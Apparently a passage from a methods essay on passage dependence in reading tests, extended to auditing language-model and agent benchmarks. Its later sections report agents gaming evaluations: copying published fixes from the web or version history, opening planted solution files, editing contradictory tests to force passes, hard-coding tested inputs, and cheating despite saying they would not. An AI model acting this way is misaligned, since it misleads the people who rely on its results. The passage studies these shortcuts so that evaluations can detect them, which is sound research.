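Question A, an invented example, has four options, and 80% of examinees answer it correctly with the passage and 40% without it. Pyrczak's index is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, so the question gives away something about its answer. Tuinman's is 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, so the success rate halves when the passage is missing. The table compares question A with three other invented questions.

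| Question | Correct with passage | Correct without passage | Pyrczak's I | Tuinman's PDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: partly guessable | 80% | 40% | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| B: hard either way | 30% | 28% | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| C: sound but fairly hard | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| D: sound and easy | 95% | 25% | 0 | 0.74 |

Almost nobody can answer B, with or without the passage, so the question may be too difficult or its key may be wrong. Yet Pyrczak's index barely distinguishes B from the two sound questions. Tuinman's index does flag B as a problem, but a test developer could easily take its value of 0.07 to mean that people can guess the answer.

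Liang describes how Scherich and Hanna gave the Nelson Reading Skills Test to about 1,600 pupils in 1977. Tuinman's index suggested that the test lacked passage dependence, but the researchers argued that the questions seemed hard for the pupils, who did no better with the passages.

Tuinman's index also mixes passage dependence with difficulty. A and C both score 0.50, although people can partly guess A and cannot guess C at all. When people without the passage perform at chance on a four-option question, the index depends only on how many answer correctly with the passage, and it cannot exceed 0.75.

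The choice of index usually has little effect on which questions look worst. Connor and Read calculated both indices for 20 questions from an English proficiency test and found a correlation of 0.95. Hastings (1983), in *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, found that these two indices and two others ranked 60 questions in very similar orders. Comparing the two success rates with the chance rate avoids most of the remaining problems, since neither index uses all three numbers.

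Small samples are a bigger problem. If 30 people guess blindly on a four-option question, there is about a 5% chance that 12 or more will be right. A developer who tested 40 sound questions this way should expect about two to show success rates of 40% or more by luck.

### Where the correct answers come from

Prior knowledge is the most obvious source. Anyone who knows why ice floats can answer "According to the passage, why does ice float?" without the passage. Several results fit this explanation. The Berlin pupils and Preston's freshmen did not need a text if its subject was familiar. On the Nelson–Denny Reading Test, which uses textbook extracts, college students did better on science questions than on others. Prior knowledge would also explain why the fourth graders in the PIRLS study beat chance on an informational text but not on stories, since nobody can know the plot of an unfamiliar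 story in advance.

One of Tuinman's findings is harder to explain this way. The fourth graders, who were the youngest pupils and presumably knew the least, did best on the questions that didn't require the passage. Liang suspects that a flaw in the test's design caused this.

Questions about the same passage can also help to answer one another. Consider three invented questions about a missing text:

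1. What is the passage mainly about? The options are "a naval war", "the discovery of a trade route", "how a port adapted as its harbour filled with sand" and "the life of a lighthouse keeper".
2. Why did large ships have to anchor a mile offshore by 1820?
3. What did the former dock workers begin to make?

Questions 2 and 3 suggest a port that ships could no longer enter and workers who had to find another trade. This makes the third option in question 1 the most likely answer. The examinee has inferred the passage's theme from the other questions and chosen the answer that fits.

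Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT, without the passages, and then asked how they had chosen their answers. Students reported using these two strategies most often, and the two were more likely than others to lead to a correct answer. Powers and Leung (1995), in *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages*, reported the same findings in almost the same words. The two publications probably describe one study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The students' accounts of their reasoning may also be incomplete, since they could have used background knowledge without noticing it.

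Other researchers have tested the role of neighbouring questions directly, with conflicting results. In 1991, Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager gave 126 undergraduates SAT questions about main ideas, shuffling the questions for some students to prevent them from using overlapping information. Shuffling affected results on some questions but made no difference overall, and students still beat chance. However, Freedle and Kostin's *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996) found that people guessed a larger share of answers correctly when a passage had more questions.

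Both results could be correct if overlap helps with only some questions. Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure of Reading Skill*, cite an estimate by Katz and colleagues that information from other questions or options helps on 25% of SAT reading items. The 1991 experiment also used only main-idea questions, which people may be able to answer from each question's options alone.

Pyrczak's 1974 experiment suggests that students can often answer reading questions without the passage. He gave main-idea questions without passages to 71 high-school students, and 64 of them scored above chance. He had told half the students that the correct choice is often more general than the others, the umbrella-term cue that Harvill later included in his test. This group did not do significantly better than the rest, perhaps because many students already knew the trick.

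Questions that ask for a particular fact are generally harder to answer without the passage than questions that require an inference. When Duffelmeyer tested 80 children in 1980, about 67% of the factual questions depended on the passage, compared with about 50% of the inference questions. A reader without the passage can make a plausible inference from the question and options, but usually can't work out an arbitrary detail. This is a problem for test developers, who often want to measure inference because it seems closer to real comprehension.

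### The dispute over the SAT

Katz and his colleagues concluded from their 1990 experiment that the SAT reading task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension". They based this on the correlations as well as the above-chance scores. If the same students do well and the same questions are hard with and without the passages, then normal scores may largely reflect whatever people use to answer without a passage. But the correlations could also arise because students with strong verbal skills are better at both reading and guessing.

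Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, of the company that develops the SAT, challenged the conclusion in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They asked what makes a question difficult when examinees do have the passage. If examinees ignored the passage, its features should have no effect on how many of them answer correctly.

Freedle and Kostin described the reading questions using 65 variables, 46 about the passage and 19 about the question. They then used regression to estimate how well these variables predicted each question's difficulty. The passage variables sometimes accounted for more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question variables accounted for little. Some of the passage variables, however, measured overlap between the passage and the question, such as whether an option repeats words from the text. According to Sorrells and Britton, Freedle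 and Kostin accepted that people can answer many questions without the passage but thought it unlikely that they do so in a real exam.

In *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), Katz and Lautenschlager replied that Freedle and Kostin had assumed the 19 question variables measured the non-passage factors. That assumption is a serious weakness if the variables left out what helps people guess. Sorrells and Britton report that Katz and Lautenschlager identified one such factor in 1995, the relative plausibility of the options. On more than 60% of the questions they used, students without the passage preferred the correct answer to the wrong ones.

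Plausibility, or how sensible an option sounds to someone who knows a little about the subject, is hard to capture by counting features of the wording. In *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, Freedle and Kostin later applied their method to 337 TOEFL listening questions. Their question variables included the number of words in the wrong options and the presence of negatives, neither of which measures plausibility. A regression that leaves plausibility out will tend to underestimate the importance of the question.

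Another limitation of the method is that features of a passage can predict difficulty even if nobody reads it, because they also affect the questions. For example, a passage about an abstract subject will tend to have questions about abstract ideas, which may be harder to guess as well as harder to answer after reading. Running the same regression on scores obtained without the passages would help separate the difficulty of the passage from the difficulty of the questions. If abstractness predicted difficulty equally well in both conditions, that would be little evidence that people had used the text.

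Freedle and Kostin also made an argument that doesn't depend on the regressions. In their 1996 paper, they suggested that people look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, and that without it they look for the theme in the questions. On this view, answering correctly without the passage takes some of the same skills as reading, so a correlation between scores with and without the passage is no reason to doubt the test.

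Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards designed their Berlin experiment partly to test this idea. They distinguished three positions. Katz and colleagues hold that normal and passage-free tests both measure something other than reading. Daneman and Hannon hold that the normal test measures reading while the passage-free test measures more general skills. Freedle and Kostin hold that both measure reading, though the passage-free test less accurately.

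To compare these positions, the researchers gave the pupils separate tests of verbal ability and of processes involved in reading. In one reading task, pupils decided which of two people a pronoun referred to. In another, they read statements about invented creatures (for example, that one was larger than a giraffe) and combined them with what they knew about real animals.

The reading measures correlated at 0.54 with scores on the normal test and 0.43 with scores on the test without texts. After the researchers controlled for verbal ability, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.17, so reading skill still contributed somewhat when pupils had no text. Verbal ability correlated more strongly than the reading measures with scores on both tests. Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards agree with Freedle and Kostin, and conclude that a reading test without texts does measure reading, though not particularly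 well.

This supports a modest version of Freedle and Kostin's position. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores, and the reading tasks require reasoning with language. The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people answering without a passage use no reading skills, but they don't show that those skills explain most of their success.

Freedle and Kostin had also suggested a more direct test of whether people who score well have a coherent understanding of the passage. Sorrells and Britton came close to this in 1997 with 347 US Air Force recruits, who read 16 technical and scientific passages. The recruits answered multiple-choice questions and rated how closely concepts from each passage were related, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. The two kinds of test measured very similar things, but both also predicted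 general ability and subject knowledge, so the similarity may not come from comprehension alone.

### What an above-chance score can establish

The two sides were partly measuring different quantities. The pass-rate formula introduced earlier includes the term P(skill not used) × P(pass | skill not used). An experiment without passages estimates the second factor, the chance of answering correctly without the skill. Freedle and Kostin's objection is about the first factor, how often people taking the normal test don't use the passage, which such an experiment doesn't estimate.

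The share of correct answers that come from people who didn't use the passage depends both on how often they answer correctly and on how many of them there are. Suppose that 80% of people who use the passage answer a question correctly, along with 40% of those who don't. If one examinee in ten doesn't use the passage, the overall success rate is 76%, and about 5% of the correct answers come from people who didn't use it. If half of them don't use it, the success rate is 60%, and a third of the correct answers come from people who didn't use it.

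How often people skip the passage probably depends on the conditions. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that half of the students in Powers and Wilson's study thought answering without reading might help if time was short, although most recommended reading the passages. People may also read a passage, fail to understand it, and answer as they would without it. Keenan and Betjemann's results suggest that some children with a reading disability do this, since they had the passages but did as well as other children only on the questions that didn't require them. This is probably the best evidence that being able to answer questions without the passage can distort real scores, although it comes from a group with unusual difficulty reading.

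An above-chance score without the passage therefore shows that a correct answer is weaker evidence of comprehension than it appears. It doesn't show that most people got their correct answers without understanding the passage, or that the test fails to measure comprehension. In most studies that compared the two conditions, people did better with the passages, and in Berlin the difference was large. The Nelson Reading Skills Test was an exception. Powers and Wilson compared 350 students who had no passages with 10,000 who did, and found differences of up to 21 percentage points on some questions. Because the 350 were verbally able, the comparison probably understates how much the passages helped.

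Even when people who haven't read the passage score at chance, some of them may already know the answer. An attractive distractor can hide this by drawing others away from the correct answer. The result also applies only to people like those tested. Ten-year-olds may be unable to guess an answer that adults would find obvious.

The definition of the target skill matters here too, as it did for the agent that reused an existing fix for OpenLibrary. Someone who uses the questions to work out the theme of a missing passage has shown a kind of comprehension. A test of general verbal reasoning could reasonably reward that, but a test meant to show whether people can understand a text in front of them should not.

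### Language models as blind examinees

Despite decades of evidence that some reading questions can be answered without the passage, test developers don't routinely check for passage dependence. A full check requires a trial in which enough people answer the questions with and without the passage, which is expensive and exposes the questions before the exam. Using language models is cheaper because they can attempt every question without the passage in a few minutes.

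Developers who trained models on reading questions found that some models could do reasonably well without the text. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) proposed that exam designers use such results to catch questions that don't require comprehension. Its models answered some questions accurately and confidently without the passage, partly because the distractors were poor. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) applied a similar check to German questions, using both people and models. It measured guessability, which is success without the text, and answerability, which is success with it, and combined the two into a single measure.

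*Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes that test developers routinely run such checks while they write and review questions. The study tried the method on 79 PIRLS questions about 12 passages, using language models in place of children who have not seen the text. It describes the method as a crude equivalent of a trial with people, but argues that it is practical enough for routine use.

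The main difficulty is that a model is a poor substitute for a ten-year-old. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* compared 11 models with American students on 489 questions from a national assessment. Without special instructions, strong models outperformed the average student in grades 4, 8 and 12. A model may therefore answer a question from knowledge that few children have. It may also have seen the passage or the answer during training, especially if the question comes from a published test, and removing the passage from the prompt wouldn't undo that exposure.

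Both problems tend to produce false alarms, so if a strong model succeeds, developers still need to find out whether children would. If it cannot beat chance over repeated attempts, most children probably can't either. Developers could run the check on every question and give only the suspicious ones to children without the passage, which would make the human trial much smaller. Agentic benchmarks avoid part of this problem because developers can withhold material from the same model they want to evaluate.

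## Withholding material from agents to find tasks that need no skill

Researchers who study reading tests withhold the passage. Many multiple-choice benchmarks for language models have no passage, so researchers hide the question instead and show the model only the options.

### Answering from the options alone

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed four open models only the answer choices from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer letter, with a margin of up to 33 percentage points. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have given the correct answers away.

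The researchers then tested whether memorisation explained the results. They showed models the question with four blank or identical options, so that only a model that had seen the item in training could know the right letter. Scores hardly rose above the baseline. They also asked LLaMA-2 to guess the missing ARC question and answer its own guess. In 43 of the cases they examined, it chose the correct answer after guessing a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions matched the original in meaning.

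Newer models are better at answering items without seeing the questions, even when a developer has already screened the items. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight shuffled orders, and scored 38.3%. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would be expected to do this on fewer than one. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on them, also without seeing the questions.

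A blind score can also overstate how much the options give away. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but only because it chose option A on 92% of items and A is the most common correct answer. To control for this habit, Ovcharov put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores what the options say will be right in exactly one position, so it averages 25%. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above this.

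The options in this exam are complete legal statements, and a model that knows the law can often tell which one is true without seeing the question. Models scored at chance on LEXam, another set of law questions, where the options are phrases like "i and iii" that mean nothing on their own.

### What a blind success proves

When a model succeeds without seeing the question, it is unclear whether it used a shortcut and whether it would do the same if it could see the question. The same doubts apply to people who answer without the passage.

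Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked into the first of these doubts in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. All 12 models they tested scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers read 180 reasoning traces to find out how. Some relied on trivial cues. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong.

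More often, the model recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question in its traces. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the correct answer and 9% when it did not. Traces may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, although these passed three standard checks. If they are roughly accurate, many of the model's successes resemble those of students who work out the theme of a missing passage.

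There is less evidence on the second doubt. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the models saw the answer options. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance elsewhere as long as the models reasoned before seeing the options. This suggests that models use the options when they can see them while reasoning. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models are much more accurate on items they can also answer from the options alone, but this could simply be because some items are easy with or without the question.

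The same two doubts apply to agents, but an agent's environment contains more material to withhold. Some experiments that withhold this material can show both what agents do and what a task allows them to do.

### Null agents and incomplete tasks

A null agent is a trivial agent that does nothing or acts without the information it needs. To run one, a developer replaces the model with a short script, submits the script's output for every task and lets the verifier score it as usual. Any pass is unearned, because the script has no skill. The test costs very little to run, since it calls no language model except perhaps a judge.

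The do-nothing agent's 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks came from a test like this. Zhu and colleagues explain that 38% of those tasks are impossible by design. The verifier passes an agent on these tasks if the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets the same credit as one that works out that it should refuse. The retail tasks are much less vulnerable to this shortcut because only 6% of them are impossible.

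Zhu and colleagues also describe a null agent that, instead of staying silent, copies the whole database into its reply. It passes another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. In those tasks, the verifier only searches the reply for a piece of database text.

For software tasks, the natural null agent is an empty patch, a submission that changes no code. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, applied it to all 642 tasks in their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of large software changes. It failed every one, as it should. However, the original grading setup would have passed a script that edited no source code but replaced a program the verifier relied on. An empty patch can't reveal this kind of flaw because it changes nothing.

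Developers could also give a real agent only part of a task. In the login example, they might withhold the bug report and leave the code. If the agent still fixed the fault, something in the environment must have revealed it. They might instead supply the bug report without the code. An agent that then wrote the project's actual fix would probably be remembering it, much like a model that picks the right letter from four blank options. Both tests are extrapolations from the options-only experiments.

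### Sealing off the cue

A developer can instead remove only the suspected cue and leave the agent everything the skill requires. The developer runs the benchmark as published, runs it again with the cue blocked, and compares the scores.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, withheld published bug fixes from agents. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, first had an auditing model read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the agent's actions but not whether the attempt had passed. In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the project's version history (git). Of the successful attempts, 63% retrieved the fix instead of deriving it.

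Cursor then reran the tasks in a stricter setup. It replaced each project's history with a single snapshot, restoring the original history only for scoring, and blocked network access except to sites that distribute software packages. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark and model | Standard setup | Sealed setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro: Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |
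| SWE-bench Multilingual: Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The cue affected rankings as well as scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was about three points ahead of Opus 4.6 Max in the standard setup and more than four points behind it in the sealed one.

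If the audit was right that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's passes on SWE-bench Pro were copies, copying accounted for about 55 of its 87 points. Yet sealing the environment for the rerun lowered its score by only 14. Assuming that sealing did not affect the other tasks, the model seems to have been able to solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the answer. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a frontier model that copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). The integrity gap can therefore be much larger than the amount by which shortcuts inflate the score.

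The sizes of these gaps are specific to Cursor's setup. Jain notes that they depend on the prompts, and that agents looked for fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used project copies that predated SWE-bench's maintainers correcting theirs by removing later history.

Sealing works only if it covers every copy of the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that recovered missing code from leftover build files, an installed copy of the same project and a parallel source folder, all of which would remain if the version history were removed. Even a harmless-looking program can provide a clue. In a case Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug using the installed version of the program, which already contained the fix. When the attempt failed, the agent concluded that a solution must exist and went looking for it.

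The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that trains coding models, reports that all four of its agentic benchmarks leaked solutions through version history or web search. The company removed the history leaks, checked its runs with a judging model and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking.

Evaluators can leave the cue in place instead of sealing it, and try to catch agents using it. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild whole programs, tried this by allowing internet access but forbidding cheating. A panel of nine judging models flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger agents, mostly for looking up source code. But the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks.

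Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did not need judges in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* because they planted the cue themselves. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and a monitor recorded any access to those files. With no warning in the instructions, GPT-5.6 opened them in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%.

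This directly estimates how often an agent uses a cue, which neither a null agent nor an options-only test can do. It covers only the planted cue, so Roth and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on reward hacking. However, the figures may overstate deliberate cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, and in one task Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to start again without it.

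### Making honest success impossible

ImpossibleBench, the benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions, removes the honest route altogether. Zhong and colleagues build each task in four steps:

1. They take a coding task that has a written specification and tests.
2. A language model alters the tests. In the "one-off" version it changes one expected value, so that a test might require 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version it adds a test that contradicts an existing one.
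3. For the SWE-bench tasks, they run the original correct patch and an empty patch against the altered tests, and discard the task if either passes. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.
4. An agent attempts the task. Its instructions are to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong. It can read and edit the tests, and it has up to ten submissions.

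On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. The next table shows how much two OpenAI models' pass rates changed between conditions.

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | 76% | 39% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, with an option to stop and ask for human help | 9% | 12% |
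| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, loosest instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, strictest instructions | 1% | 33% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Even so, much of what the benchmark measures seems to be a tendency to avoid ending a task without a pass, which offering an acceptable way to stop can reduce.

Models from 2026 have not improved on these rates. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on 100 ImpossibleBench samples each, and each passed 78–100% of them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas. The two parts of that experiment used different tasks, but the result is still a reason not to rely on what a model says it would do.

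A pass on an impossible task violates the specification and is unearned, but it may not be deliberate reward hacking. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 made its code prefer an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. They could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that altering the tests had broken the test file itself in 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones, for example by leaving code that would not compile. The check in step 3 cannot catch this because it looks for test files that fail every patch, as a broken file does. An agent that edits a broken test file may be repairing it, while an agent that leaves it alone cannot pass, so the published rates could be too high or too low.

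GPT-5's 76% comes from tasks where honest work cannot succeed. On a normal benchmark it often can, so 76% also shouldn't be read as the share of GPT-5's ordinary passes that are unearned. The four models that passed 78–100% of the impossible tasks exploited at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. The four also ranked differently, with GLM-5.2 opening the planted files most often but passing the fewest impossible tasks.

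Difficulty had opposite effects in the two designs. Agents opened planted solutions more often on harder tasks, but passed impossible tasks more often when the original task was easy. This is probably because copying a file takes no understanding, while writing code that satisfies a contradictory test requires the agent to understand the program.

### A dependence index for agent tasks

Tuinman's index, 1 − p(out)/p(in), needs two versions for agent tasks, because a developer can withhold either what the skill needs or a cue:

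Material dependence = 1 − p(pass, needed material withheld) / p(pass, full task)

Cue dependence = 1 − p(pass, cue sealed) / p(pass, full task)

A sound task has a material dependence near 1 and a cue dependence near 0. The following tasks are invented.

| Task | Full task | Material withheld | Cue sealed | Material dependence | Cue dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: sound | 80% | 0% | 80% | 1.00 | 0 |
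| F: fix available in the version history | 90% | 0% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| G: verifier accepts almost any edit | 60% | 45% | 60% | 0.25 | 0 |
| H: impossible request, passed by doing nothing | 40% | 100% | 40% | −1.50 | 0 |

Tasks E and F have the same material dependence, although sealing the history eliminates half of the passes on F. Cue dependence captures this difference but misses G and H, because sealing the history does not fix a weak verifier, so a developer needs both measures.

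On τ-bench's airline tasks, the do-nothing agent passed 38% and the GPT-4o agent 35%, so material dependence is 1 − 38/35 = −0.09. This average combines impossible tasks, which the do-nothing agent always passes, with ordinary tasks, which it never passes, so calculating the index for each task is more useful. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's scores give a cue dependence of 0.28 for Composer 2.5 and 0.16 for Opus 4.8 Max, so each value applies only to a particular agent on a particular benchmark.

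Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, also calculated material dependence for multiple-choice benchmarks. Without the passages, models lost an average of 56% of their accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, and 43% on RACE. Without the images, they lost 35% on MMMU-Pro. These figures look low partly because guessing limits material dependence to about 0.75 on four-option questions. In agentic tasks, blind guessing almost always fails, so material dependence can reach 1.

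The index still has the weakness that the reading researchers found. If almost no agents pass the full task, the ratio is unstable or undefined, so developers should report the pass rates with and without the material alongside it. They also need repeated runs, because an agent with a 10% chance of passing without the material would fail 20 attempts in a row about 12% of the time, and the task would wrongly appear to require the material.

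### What replaces the chance level

On a multiple-choice test, the number of options determines the chance level. Eltahir and colleagues lower it by pooling the options from several questions about the same text and having the model assign one to each question. For five questions with four options each, the probability of guessing all five correctly falls from 1 in 1,024 to 15!/20!, or about 1 in 1.9 million.

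No such formula exists for a task like repairing a login system, because nobody can list all the possible patches. A developer has to measure the floor instead, by running several null agents and recording the best result on each task. One agent might do nothing, another might return everything it can find, and a third might make a trivial change. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers similarly includes checking whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer, guessing, or making a trivial change to the environment.

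Measured floors are useful even when the chance level is known. In the Ukrainian exam, always choosing A scored 28.9% and always choosing the option with the most words scored 30.1%, so a score of 30% would not show that a model could do more than follow one of these rules.

A floor of zero means that an agent without information cannot pass, but it doesn't rule out most of the serious shortcuts, which work by supplying the information. Nobody could guess the answer to a Cybench task, but an agent can copy it from a published walkthrough. Likewise, a random patch would presumably never pass SWE-bench Pro, yet Opus 4.8 Max copied most of its successful fixes on that benchmark. The low guessing rate makes it very unlikely that those passes were luck, but it doesn't show that the agent worked out the fixes itself.

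### Where withholding fails

Withholding material can remove something an honest solution needs. Programmers often read a project's history to learn why the code is written as it is, and Cursor's single snapshot deleted that history along with the leaked fix. Blocking the network can also prevent an agent from installing ordinary software. Some of the drop in a sealed score may therefore come from honest work the agent could no longer do. Jain accepts that open access is appropriate when a benchmark is meant to test how well agents use everything around a real project.

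Dan and colleagues guarded against this problem by checking that the reference solution passed every task and that at least one agent solved each task under their restrictions. They also found that blocking one route can lead agents to try another. Some agents that could not download a software component made a fake version of it outside their patch. These attempts passed in the agent's own environment but failed when the researchers applied the patch to a clean copy of the project.

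No kind of sealing stops an agent from using a solution it has memorised. The fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were public before the developers trained the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still remember a fix that their restrictions stop it from retrieving. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the sealed environment, and nobody knows how much of that came from memory. Testing on new or private tasks would give a better idea.

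A test that withholds material can reveal only the flaws that the agent taking it is able to exploit. Dan and colleagues discarded one task whose tests covered only the error cases of a new storage feature, so code that always reported failure would have passed. Submitting an empty patch would probably not have revealed this flaw, because the tests needed the new functions to exist. Ovcharov's results suggest that a stronger agent finds more flawed items, but that later models may find others, since GPT-5.6 could answer about half of the items that had passed the check with Haiku. Developers who rely on these checks will probably have to repeat them with each new generation of models.

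## Distractor analysis when a task has no answer options

Distractor analysis uses the results of a normal exam. Testers count how many examinees chose each option and compare the choices of strong and weak examinees. This takes almost no extra work, because the answer sheets already record the choices, and it can reveal a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a distractor (a wrong option) that nobody chooses.

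### What the wrong answers reveal

Suppose an exam asks "Which planet has the most known moons?" and the item writer, using a textbook from the early 2010s, has marked Jupiter as the correct answer. The table shows invented results for 300 examinees, split into three groups of 100 by their scores on the rest of the exam.

| Option | Strong | Middle | Weak | Share of all | Correlation with score |
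|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter (marked as the key) | 20 | 38 | 46 | 35% | −0.22 |
| Saturn | 74 | 44 | 22 | 47% | 0.43 |
| Neptune | 5 | 14 | 27 | 15% | −0.25 |
| Mercury | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3% | −0.09 |

Testers usually start with the share of examinees who chose each option. A common rule of thumb is that a distractor doesn't function if fewer than 5% of them choose it. Mercury falls below that threshold, so the item effectively has three options, and a blind guess succeeds a third of the time instead of a quarter. The rule depends on who takes the exam, since a very strong class will leave even good distractors below 5%.

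The correlation shows whether an option attracts strong or weak examinees:

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average exam score of those who chose the option, M₀ is the average for everyone else, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share who chose the option. In the table, strong examinees count as 1, middle ones as 0 and weak ones as −1. The correlation should be positive for the key and negative for the distractors.

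Here the signs for Jupiter and Saturn are reversed. Three-quarters of the strong examinees chose Saturn, while Jupiter, the keyed answer, was most popular among the weak. The most likely explanation is an error in the key, and the key is in fact wrong, because astronomers have since confirmed many more moons around Saturn. If the strong examinees had split evenly between the two planets, the tester would suspect an ambiguous question with two defensible answers. The tester can use the numbers only to find the item to look at, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what is wrong with it.

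Three groups give a coarse picture, so testers with enough data draw a curve for each option, showing how the probability of choosing it changes with ability. R. Darrell Bock's nominal response model, published in 1972, is the standard way to fit such curves:

P(option k | θ) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

θ is the examinee's ability, cₖ reflects the general popularity of option k, and aₖ governs how its appeal changes as ability rises. The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. The model implies that each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of choosing one option over another by a constant factor. In the table, the odds of choosing Saturn over Jupiter rise from about 0.5 among weak examinees to 1.2 in the middle group and 3.7 among the strong. The option with the largest a wins out at high ability, so a tester should worry whenever that option is not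 the key. The curve for a distractor can also peak in the middle, which often means that it captures a common half-understanding.

Distractor analysis gives only indirect evidence of test-wiseness, because responses don't show whether an examinee knew the answer or just picked the longest option. If weak examinees choose the key over the distractors surprisingly often, a cue may be giving the answer away, but the question may also just be easy.

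An agentic task provides even less information, because its verifier returns only a pass or a fail and the failures do not fall into a short list of wrong answers. A hundred failed attempts at the login task could contain a hundred different patches. Shortcut solutions are also counted among the passes, which distractor analysis treats as a single option. Benchmark designers therefore need a substitute for answer options.

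### Sorting attempts by route

An evaluator could treat the different ways of attempting a task as its answer options. The next table does this for the login task, with invented results for 100 attempts each by strong, middling and weak agents.

| Route | Verifier's result | Strong | Middle | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed and repaired the fault | Pass | 52 | 40 | 15 |
| Copied a later fix from the version history | Pass | 38 | 25 | 5 |
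| Wrote code that recognises the tested inputs | Pass | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Made a wrong repair | Fail | 6 | 17 | 38 |
| Made no repair | Fail | 2 | 8 | 22 |

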